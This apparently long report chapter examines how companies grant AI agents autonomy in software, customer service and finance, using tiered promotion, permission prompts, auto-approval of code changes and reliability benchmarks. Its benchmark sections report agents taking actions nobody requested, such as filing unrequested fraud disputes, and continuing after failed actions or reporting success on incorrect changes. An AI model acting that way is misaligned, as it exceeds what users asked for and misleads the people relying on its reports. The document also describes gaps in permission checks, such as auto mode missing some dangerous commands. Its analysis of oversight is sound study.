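*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system, already in use, that promotes and demotes agents that repair faults in a major cloud provider's network. Malik works for Microsoft Azure's networking group. The agents have five levels of autonomy, from giving advice to refining their own procedures. To be promoted, they must meet thresholds on several measures for a minimum period, including how many incidents they resolve correctly, how often they act needlessly or wrongly, and how often people overrule them. If they fail too often on one type of fault, they automatically drop to a lower level for that type. If failures rise across all types, the whole system can go back to giving advice.

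The agents resolved over 90% of well-understood faults without human help. They made needless repairs in under 5% of cases, none of which affected customers. But Malik doesn't report the thresholds or the number of incidents. If there were 100 needless repairs, for example, the true rate of harm could still be almost 3%, even though none of the 100 caused any.

*HAIF* also makes demotion much quicker than promotion. An agent drops a tier after one critical error or two consecutive cycles above the error threshold, and any team member can demote it without formal approval. This makes sense when undetected errors are expensive. In the invoice example at q = 0.5, a month of unnecessary checks on 1,000 invoices costs at most $3,000, while a month without checks at a 2% error rate costs about $37,000 more than checking. Quick demotion matters much less at q = 0.99, where a month without checks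 would cost only about $2,200 more than checking even if the error rate rose to 10%.

A company also has to avoid demoting agents because of bad luck. Suppose it audits 200 cases a month, finds every error, and demotes the agent if there are six or more. An agent with a 1% error rate would be demoted in fewer than 2% of months, while one whose rate had risen to 5% would be demoted within a month about 94% of the time. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests a waiting period between tier changes, so that an agent near the threshold doesn't keep moving up and down.

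### Do tiers go out of date?

A task's tier can become too permissive when conditions change, or too strict when the agent's model improves. A vendor may replace the model after a company has collected months of evidence about the agent. The task can also change, for instance when suppliers adopt a new invoice format.

The right level of autonomy depends on the task, and also on the model whenever the decision is close. In the invoice example, halving the error rate was enough to make the clerk's check unnecessary at q = 0.95. Yoon argues that the right level depends on the task and "has nothing to do with the model". This is partly right, since a better model can't make a permanent deletion reversible.

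Tiers should change with the evidence. *HAIF* specifies how to assess a task, not which tasks AI can do, so new results lead to a new tier. It describes its thresholds as estimates that still need testing. IMDA recommends deciding in advance what will trigger a review, such as a new model, different tools, a change in the business or worse performance. A small change to the agent's instructions may need only a light review. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for programming agents, would automatically demote an agent if an upgrade made its results on repeated tests worse than a set limit.

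This may still be too slow, because a company that handles 100 invoices of one type a month needs three months to collect 299 new cases, and another model may arrive before then. The company can save time by keeping several hundred past invoices with known answers and testing each new model on them before switching. These invoices should resemble current ones, and the company shouldn't have used them to improve the agent's instructions.

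Outside testers may also help. In October, Singapore's government was reviewing its frameworks for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). A week later, AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported that IMDA had introduced a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for testing firms.

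But good results in a test environment don't prove that an agent will use live tools safely. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* treats test results as evidence only about the environment they came from, and doesn't count good analysis as evidence that an agent can act alone. After a new model passes the stored cases, the invoice company could have a clerk approve the model's payments for a few weeks before restoring the old tier.

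## Which tasks do software teams let agents finish alone?

Many software teams now let an agent write and test code for hours without approving each step. Fewer let it release the code before a person has reviewed it, and those that do mostly limit this to small changes outside sensitive areas such as payments and logins.

### Why software came first

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool uses in Anthropic's sample of its customers' agents, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The sample overrepresents long programming jobs, but Anthropic also plausibly suggests that software leads because agents' work is easier to check there. A team can run code to see whether it works, compare it with the previous version, and review it before release. Checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot more effort.

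Software teams can also limit the damage after release. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Meta usually release a change in stages, watch the logs and roll it back if something breaks. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, describes a similar routine in *AI is approving our pull requests* (pull requests are proposed code changes). New code goes live an average of 12 minutes after merging, and the engineer responsible has to watch it and be ready to roll it back. In terms of the checking rule, tests make φ high with little effort, and quick rollback makes many of the remaining errors easy to fix.

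The errors that escape neither fail a test nor visibly break anything. For example, a billing page may work perfectly for everyone who uses it as intended, but show one customer another customer's invoices if they change a number in the web address. Tests check what a program should do more often than what an attacker could make it do. Rolling back the page doesn't help once somebody has copied the invoices. Poor design is even harder to notice, because the code works today and only makes later changes slower and riskier.

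Automated review catches some of these errors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was worse designed than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as well designed by mid-2026, though some disagreed.

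### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study drew on two sources. Its sample of almost a million tool uses came from the public API, through which thousands of customers run their own agents, but Anthropic could not link the tool uses into sessions. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is only one product. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records from either source, so Claude classified them.

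In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops.)

Anthropic thinks the form of oversight changes as users gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 sessions, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), fits this view. People made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it and did more work per instruction for people who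 knew the subject well. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), Osmani puts people's share of planning decisions at about 70% and Claude's share of execution decisions at about 80%.

The same figures could also mean that oversight is getting weaker. Only 32% of interruptions corrected the agent or gave it missing technical context. Users also interrupted because the agent was slow or doing too much, or because they already had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

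The comparison may not show how individual users change, either. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

In the API data, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. This looks like the opposite of what the checking rule recommends, since agents presumably make more errors on complex tasks. But approving every step of a long task is impractical, and the API data wouldn't show whether a customer who approved none of the steps tested the finished compiler.

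Oversight has changed form, but it is unclear whether it has weakened, because Anthropic didn't measure what share of errors users caught before and after the change. Giving up permission prompts may reduce protection only slightly, since the testers in Anthropic's later experiment approved most dangerous commands anyway. But watching an agent works only if the user has time to interrupt it or a way to undo the action. Watching seems a reasonable substitute for approval when an agent edits files under version control, but a poor one when the agent can delete a live database in nine seconds.

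Some of the oversight now depends on the agent. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increase faster than users' interruptions as tasks get harder. These questions help only with errors the agent suspects.

### Did users choose by risk or by convenience?

By June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, according to Anthropic. 62% of users had at some point either used this mode or told Claude Code to stop asking permission for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

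Users' approval rules suggest that convenience matters a great deal. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many users approved every command that runs Python, which in practice is close to approving everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger. Someone choosing by risk might approve only harmless commands, such as listing files, and keep the prompt for the rest.

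Anthropic's engineers blame fatigue. A sandbox that isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer is safer, but users have to configure it for each new capability, according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode. Osmani calls it "permission laundering" when people tire of approvals and give an agent far more access than it needs.

Convenience probably explains most of the broad rules, but the sessions that bypass prompts are harder to interpret. A programmer who runs an agent in a disposable copy of a project, with no access to live data, has a good reason to skip the prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions were like this, so the 25% could include a fair number of sensible decisions.

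Auto mode, introduced later, suspends the broadest of these rules while it is on, so that an agent can't avoid the automated check by running everything through Python. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

### Where people still check

Some companies that leave agents unattended still review the finished code. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's profile of three customers, describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and had three code changes ready for the morning. Such agents run experiments to improve a measurable score, so they can measure their progress without asking anyone. At Adobe, according to Anthropic, agents build and verify pricing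 and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes.

Reviewing the finished change takes one decision instead of dozens, and the reviewer can see how the edits fit together. It doesn't protect against what the agent does along the way, such as sending a message or changing a live server. The engineers in Vorwerck's profile therefore treat those actions separately:

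- At Nuro, engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it.
- The same Nuro engineer leaves auto mode when the agent reviews a colleague's code, and reads each review before it goes out.
- At Garner Health, a healthcare company, the manager of platform engineering configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.
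- At Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, a cloud engineer checks each action by hand when the agent is working on production infrastructure.

These choices closely match how reversible each action is, since the engineers kept control of the ones that are hardest to undo. But Anthropic picked satisfied customers for the profile, which gives no error rates.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. They tended to hand over work that was easy to verify, self-contained or unimportant enough that code quality didn't matter much. They kept high-level design and decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organisation for themselves.

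They also delegated work because it was boring. One said that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. But boredom is a poor guide to risk, because some dull tasks, such as checking that a backup works, are risky to get wrong.

The survey wasn't anonymous, and people who liked Claude may have been more willing to answer. Some respondents may also have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, and others a light check. The best models they had were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which are now well out of date.

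*When AI builds itself* reports the closest successor, a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, but the poll asked how much more they produced with AI, not how much they delegated. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Engineers still directed Claude and reviewed the results, so this doesn't mean it finished 80% of the work alone. Its success rate on the most open-ended tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months to 76%, as judged by another Claude model. Staff could therefore probably delegate more than in 2025, but engineers who handed over such tasks without checking the results would still have got a bad one about a quarter of the time.

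### Merging without human review

Agents produce code faster than people can review it. At Assembled, a software company, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16 after engineers adopted coding agents (Wang, 2026, *Code review bottlenecks*). Reviews are not always thorough, either. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that people had approved over half of the changes in that codebase without comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

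Assembled, Vercel and several other companies now let an AI reviewer approve low-risk changes. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, describes a variant at Ona, which sells tools for AI-assisted programming, where the AI approves the change but a person still has to press the merge button. The table compares four sets of rules. Reverting a change means undoing it after merging.

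| Company | What counts as low risk | How many changes skip human review | How many people later reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A low predicted risk of an incident, and approval by an AI reviewer. Open-source code and code under financial-reporting rules don't qualify. | Over 331,000 merged after automated review | A third of the rate for other changes |
| Vercel | Styling, tests, documentation and similar work, in fewer than 100 files. Logins, payments, security, data integrity and infrastructure don't qualify. | 58% in its largest codebase | 0 of 671 |
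| Intercom | Small changes that pass separate AI checks of safety, logic and purpose | Over 19% in its two main codebases | None in a pilot of just over 100 |
| Ona | Under 1,000 lines, with no changes to databases, shared data formats, infrastructure, logins or audit logs | Share not given; a person still merges | Not given |

Vercel introduced its system in stages. The AI first labelled each change as low or high risk without affecting how the team handled it, then also posted its reasoning for engineers to challenge, and finally began approving changes. During the trial, the team reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference.

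But the two groups aren't quite comparable, because review was voluntary for low-risk changes and engineers may have requested it when they were less sure of their work. There were also only two reverts, and if the groups had the same true revert rate, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time.

The result still gives a useful upper limit. Vercel calculates that the revert rate for unreviewed changes is probably below 0.6%. Suppose a review takes $20 of an engineer's time and catches half of the bad changes. Even at a revert rate of 0.6%, the review saves money only if a bad change costs about $6,700 more to deal with after release than during review, which is more than a wrong colour on a marketing page would cost.

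The larger danger is that the AI labels a risky change as low risk. Vercel's AI labels 92% of security changes as high risk, so the other 8% could go through without human review. Some of those may be harmless, and a separate rule requires a person to approve changes to protected files. Human review doesn't catch every problem either. The only rollback in the trial that involved an incident came from a change that the AI had labelled high risk and a person had approved.

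At Meta, changes that went through automated review caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes, but Meta chose them because they were unlikely to cause incidents. In an example from Adams and colleagues, Meta's risk model flags 10% of all changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, so a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. A large gap would appear even if the automated review caught nothing. The 331,000 changes also include some that people wrote and some from fixed programs that don't use AI, so they don't show what agents can do alone.

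Meta later relaxed its risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say that safety didn't decline, but they report only overall rates, which can't show whether the newly eligible changes did worse.

Meta's method for deciding which agents to trust is more persuasive than its incident rates. Its coding agent works from sets of instructions for particular jobs, such as removing unused code. A set can skip human review only if, over the previous 60 days, it caused no production incidents, had few changes reverted or rejected, and produced a minimum number of merged changes. Meta also caps how many changes each set can merge in a day, which limits the damage if an error repeats, and delays merging so that a person can still object.

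Intercom says that its AI-written backend code had a revert rate of 0.53%, compared with 5.39% for code that people wrote. These rates compare code by who wrote it rather than who approved it. Agents now drive over 93% of Intercom's changes, so the work left to people may well be unusual or difficult. The pilot is more relevant, but 100 changes without a revert are compatible with a true revert rate of almost 3%.

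At Ona, the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes. Auditors can hold the person who merges the change accountable, but that person doesn't have to read the code first. Stark says engineers now merge as soon as the approval arrives, so changes probably get less human review than the rule suggests.

Revert rates also leave out the errors that are hardest to notice. Engineers often fix a small bug with another change instead of reverting the first one, and they can't revert a security flaw they haven't found. A low revert rate is therefore good evidence that the pages still load, but only weak evidence that they are secure. Auditing a sample of the automatically merged changes would give a better estimate of the error rate, but neither Vercel nor Intercom reports such an audit.

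### Approval rules after outages

In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that shows customers their cloud costs had an outage in one region. The Financial Times linked the outage to an AI agent. According to The Stack, a senior Amazon employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

Amazon denies that AI was the cause. It blames misconfigured access controls and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. But it also introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule is about access for agents.

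Both accounts could be true. Overly broad permissions could have made the outage possible, and the lack of a check beforehand could have meant that nobody was able to prevent it. Narrower permissions would have limited what the agent could do, while peer review requires someone to approve an action before the agent takes it. It makes sense to have both for a live system.

Amazon disputes a stricter rule that was widely reported in March 2026. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that after outages on Amazon's shopping site, junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change. Amazon says that it introduced no such requirement, that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages.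 Only the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents.

Amazon has confirmed that it tightened human approval for production access, but not for AI-written code. It says the one incident in March that involved AI happened because an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Requiring approval for the agent's own actions would not have prevented this, because a person made the change.

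## Which tasks do customer service teams let agents finish alone?

Customer service teams commonly let an agent answer questions and look up orders by itself, but keep more control over anything that gives a customer money. At L'Oréal's YSL Beauty and Kiehl's brands, for example, AI can answer shoppers' questions and track their orders, while human advisers issue discount codes, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026).

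Service teams have a harder time finding errors than programmers do. A company can't test every answer it gives, and customers are poor judges because they didn't know the answer when they asked.

### Answers, account changes and money

The table applies the checking rule to three invented errors. It assumes that the agent gets 2% of each kind of task wrong, and that a person's check costs $3 and finds 80% of errors.

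| Task | Example of an error | Who would notice | Loss | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | Wrong opening hours | The customer, at a locked door | $1 | 2 cents |
| Changing an account | Wrong delivery address | The customer, when the parcel doesn't arrive | $15 | 24 cents |
| Granting money | Refund for an item the customer kept | Probably nobody | $400 | $6.40 |

Only the refund is worth checking. With these figures, a check saves more than it costs on refunds above about $190, so the company could let the agent issue refunds up to that amount and have a person approve anything larger.

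Besides capping each refund, the company needs a limit per customer and per day, because customers may learn that the agent approves almost anything below the cap and then ask again or tell other people. It should also track the error rate. If 10% of refunds were wrong, the cap should fall to about $38.

An account change can do far more harm than a wrong refund if the person asking is an impostor, as with the password resets at Dayos. It is safer to have a separate program verify the customer before the agent gets access to the account, because nobody can persuade that program to make an exception.

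Identity checks also stop genuine customers, especially on the phone. Voice agents failed most often at authentication in tests for *τ³-Bench*, a benchmark from Sierra, which sells customer service agents. An agent that mishears one letter of a name or email address can't find the account, and the rest of the call fails too. Turning away a genuine customer is annoying, but it usually does much less harm than letting in an impostor.

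### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A wrong answer can cost as much as a wrong refund if the question is about money. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of getting their ticket. But Air Canada didn't accept claims after travel, and the chatbot had linked to a page that explained this.

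Moffatt bought tickets at the full fare, applied for the reduction on 17 November, and was still writing to the airline in February. An Air Canada representative then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against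 another.

Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision, so it carries limited weight as a precedent. But the reasoning would apply just as well to a more capable agent.

The company pays for a wrong answer only when a customer pursues a claim, and few people will spend months on a claim for C$650. Suppose the chatbot gives 100 customers the same wrong advice, each loses as much as Moffatt did, and five of them win a similar order. The airline pays about C$4,100, while the other 95 customers lose about C$62,000. An airline that estimated the cost of a wrong answer from the compensation it paid would therefore check the chatbot far too little.

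*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a safeguard that might have caught this error. Before a customer sees a reply from Javo, an AI sales agent, a filter checks any price, discount or policy statement in the reply against the website's data. Such a filter works only if the data are right and up to date.

### Errors that count as successes

Moffatt asked a question, got a clear answer and bought a ticket, so the chat probably looked like a success at the time. Many companies would count a chat like this as resolved because the customer left without asking for a person, and they would also do so if the customer had given up.

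Suppose an agent receives 1,000 chats, passes 300 to human staff and closes the other 700 itself. It gets 60 of those 700 wrong. Of the 60 customers affected, 20 get in touch again within a week, 15 give up, and 25 believe the wrong answer. Five of the 60 eventually complain.

| Measure | Result | Wrong answers it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution rate | 70% of all chats | None |
| Repeat contact within a week | 20 customers with wrong answers | 20 of 60 |
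| Complaints | 5 customers | 5 of 60 |
| Audited correctness | 91.4% of closed chats | All 60, if thorough auditors read every chat |

Mistakes can raise the agent's resolution rate. If the agent had passed those 60 chats to people instead, the rate would have fallen from 70% to 64%.

Repeat contact is a better measure but hard to interpret, because customers also come back for other reasons. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace, customers contacted support again about the same issue within seven days of 43% of chats. At that rate, about 300 of the 700 customers would have come back, and nobody would notice an extra 20. Customer ratings are also incomplete, since only 17% of the Taobao chats received one.

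Auditing closed chats finds customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer, though it takes staff time. A random sample of 200 should include about 17 that the agent got wrong. The auditor has to compare each chat with the company's policy and the customer's account, because a wrong answer given politely and confidently looks fine in a transcript.

### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and L'Oréal

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. The average resolution time was under two minutes. According to Fortune (2025), Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that giving too much weight to cost had led to "lower quality". Klarna began a pilot to recruit human agents.

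Klarna's shift was smaller than it sounds. The assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, and one aim of the pilot was to replace outsourced workers rather than the AI, according to CX Dive. By early 2026, Klarna said the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, a note by the investment research firm Sacra. Klarna seems to have improved human service for customers who need it while leaving routine questions to the AI.

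Klarna also reported that response times had improved by 82% and repeat issues had fallen by 25%. Fewer repeat issues could mean that the assistant solved more problems or that more customers gave up. It is also unclear whether Siemiatkowski's "lower quality" referred to wrong answers or to correct ones that customers found unhelpful.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, but it later reversed the decision. The bot only sorted incoming calls, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, so it wasn't finishing most of the work itself. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reported. The Finance Sector Union called this a lie. The union said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones,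 according to TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn*.

In August the bank told Information Age that it had been wrong to decide it didn't need the 45 jobs. The cuts looked too large even by the bank's own figure. If a call takes 15 minutes, 2,000 calls a week are 500 hours of work, or about 14 full-time jobs. It is unclear whether calls rose or fell, but even a fall would have been weak evidence that the bot was working, because people who hang up in frustration also reduce the number of calls that reach staff.

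In October 2026, PYMNTS reported that L'Oréal's AI tools had cut the time to handle a case by 64%. To issue a discount code, an adviser used to spend 10 minutes clicking through about 15 screens, and now types a request. So at least part of the saving comes from AI that helps employees, not from agents that finish cases alone. Handling time also doesn't show whether customers got the right answer.

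### When should a person take over?

Alibaba tested an agent in a randomised experiment on Taobao in August 2024. Of 647 customer service workers, 302 supervised the agent on standardised problems while handling their other chats themselves. The rest worked without it. Standardised problems made up 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the study. Wang and colleagues found that the agent cut the average duration of chats about these problems by 16.8% and had no significant effect on repeat contact, but lowered customer ratings by 0.41 points out of 5. Alibaba extended the system to all its workers the day after the experiment ended.

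The agent finished 35% of its 11,069 chats alone. It worked on each of the others until the chat was escalated, either because monitoring software detected a problem or the supervisor chose to step in. The table compares each group with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

| How the chat went | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No significant change | −0.86 |
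| Software detected a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 percentage points | −0.93 |
| The supervisor stepped in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that people should take over chats early. The software usually detected customers' frustration late in a chat, and workers who took over at that point replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Chow's escalation rule, by contrast, assumes that the person correctly handles every case the agent hands over. A company would probably do better to escalate when a lookup fails or a request falls outside the agent's instructions than to wait until the customer is angry.

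The workers' pay may have made this worse. They earned a quality bonus on chats the agent couldn't take, but were apparently paid only by volume for chats it could. This gave them less reason to make an effort with an angry customer the agent had failed to help.

The comparisons in the table are weaker evidence than the overall results. Although Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the agent, which customers became frustrated wasn't random. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics of the chat, customer and worker, but those can't identify which customers in the other group would have become just as frustrated. Part of the 0.93-point drop may therefore come from comparing angry customers with calmer ones.

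That problem makes the low ratings for the agent's solo chats more worrying, because those chats were probably the easiest cases. Wang and colleagues attribute the ratings to the agent's style because repeat contact didn't rise, but customers who gave up might also leave a bad rating and never come back. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured duration, ratings and repeat contact, but not whether the answers were correct.

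From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). This makes escalation more expensive for companies with few staff, but fewer customers should give up unnoticed.

### Agents that sell without a supervisor

Sales agents have done better in experiments. Tannenbaum ran a randomized experiment on visitors to 100 websites between May and September 2026. On 20 sites that already had human chat staff, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with the AI agent Javo bought, booked or became qualified leads, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Each conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with a person. Returns, complaints and unsupported claims about products stayed within limits Tannenbaum set in advance.

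Tannenbaum works for the company that makes Javo. The comparison covers only visitors who started a chat, and Javo and the human staff may have attracted different visitors, because Javo greeted people after 25 seconds on product pages while the staff used each site's usual chat window.

Javo could also take only a few kinds of action. It could search the catalogue, fill a basket or start a booking, but it couldn't offer discounts outside the site's policy, and it passed customers to a person on request. On financial advisers' sites, it could explain services and book consultations but not recommend investments. A customer who gets a poor recommendation can often decline it or return the product, which gives the company another chance to find the error.

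Tannenbaum also cites a 2025 study by Fang and colleagues in which a sales chatbot on a large international shopping platform raised sales by 16.3%, with no increase in returns or fall in ratings. The study compared the chatbot with no service, so it doesn't show whether a person would have sold more.

### Eight customers in a row

An agent that usually succeeds may still be unreliable when many customers make the same request. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that eight customers all get the right result is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

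*τ-bench* (2024), a test for customer service agents, introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. Each task has a simulated customer with a goal, a database and a set of policy rules, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes. If the agent succeeds in c out of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

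where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, an agent that succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts has a pass^4 of 1,365 ÷ 4,845, or 28%. The benchmark then averages this over all tasks.

In the original test, GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt and 25% in all eight attempts, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only 2% of them eight times in a row. So the agent was dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

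Models have since nearly solved parts of the benchmark. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a top score of 99.3% on telephone support, and OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* listed a top score of 80.0% on airline tasks as of 20 November 2026. Both scores are for single attempts.

The current version, τ³-bench, adds a much harder test in which the agent works for a simulated bank. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) gave agents 698 documents about the bank's products and rules. The average task requires between nine and ten actions and information from almost 19 documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card. The bank's rules and the card's history require the agent to cancel the card instead, so freezing it would be an error even though it would satisfy the customer.

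| Bank test | Best score in one attempt | Best score in all of four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| At launch, March 2026 | 25.5% (GPT-5.2) | 13.4% |
| May 2026 | 37.4% (GPT-5.5) | 20.6% (GPT-5.5) |
| Latest | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) | Not published |

The May figures come from Sierra's *τ-knowledge* and the latest from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. At launch, the best model completed just 39.7% of tasks even when Shi and colleagues gave it exactly the documents it needed. Sierra also found that many models did what the customer asked but then took actions nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card. The customer might not notice the dispute until much later.

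Voice agents have improved quickly but still score worse than text agents. Sierra reports that the best score on its voice tests rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for text agents.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 business tasks, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 58.3%, and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, in 57.4%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks, but Kimi-K3 did so on only 17.6%.

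Many of the failed attempts ended without any visible problem. On average, about 80% of failures happened because a model couldn't recover from a failed lookup or action, and sometimes it continued as if the action had worked. In another 10%, the model changed a record incorrectly, sometimes while reporting success. For Claude Opus 5, incorrect changes made up 2% of failures and less than 1% of all attempts.

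These scores show why a company should test each type of request repeatedly. Claude Opus 5 would be a poor choice to handle all 507 tasks alone, but a company could find the half that it gets right every time and give it only those. It also completed 81% of retail attempts but only 50% of travel bookings. The scores don't give an error rate for a real help desk, because the customers were simulated and ordinary inquiries may be much easier.

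Twenty correct attempts are enough to select candidates, but they show only that the error rate is probably below 14%, so the company should keep auditing the requests that pass.

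## Which tasks do financial firms let agents finish alone?

In the cases that financial firms have published, agents read documents, draft reports and post routine entries in the accounts, while people approve payments and decisions about customers. Finance has more ready-made controls than customer service because accountants worried about unnoticed errors long before AI agents existed. These controls are good at finding missing money but often miss errors of judgement.

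### From documents to trades

The table compares the main kinds of work, using invented errors.

| Task | Example of an error | Who would notice | What it can cost | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document work | A report on a client leaves out one of their companies | A reviewer who reads the original documents | Depends on the decision it leads to | Yes, until someone relies on it |
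| Bookkeeping | An expense in the wrong account | Possibly nobody | Misleading accounts or a wrong tax bill | Usually, with a correcting entry |
| Expense approval | A family dinner passes as a client dinner | Probably nobody | The price of the dinner | Often, by deducting it from a later claim |
| Payments | Paying a forged invoice | The real supplier, weeks later | The whole payment | Only for a short time |
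| Credit | A loan to someone who can't repay it | The lender, months later | Much of the loan | Rarely |
| Trading | An order with an extra zero | A trader, within minutes | Depends on how far the price moves | Only by trading back at the new price |

Expense claims are like the refunds in the customer service example. If 2% of claims are wrong and a $3 check finds 80% of the errors, checking saves more than it costs only on claims above about $190. A company could let an agent approve smaller claims, with a monthly limit for each employee to discourage people from splitting large claims to avoid the check.

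A lender's wrong refusals can go unnoticed forever. A borrower who shouldn't have got a loan eventually stops paying, but the lender never learns that an applicant it turned down would have repaid. If an agent refuses too many good applicants, the lender's default rate may even fall.

Firms notice trading errors quickly, but the losses can grow by the minute. Limits on order size and total position probably protect a firm better than a person trying to review orders at that speed.

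IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that a person should approve. It also advises companies not to run an unmodified version of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, on systems that handle financial transactions.

### What do the existing controls catch?

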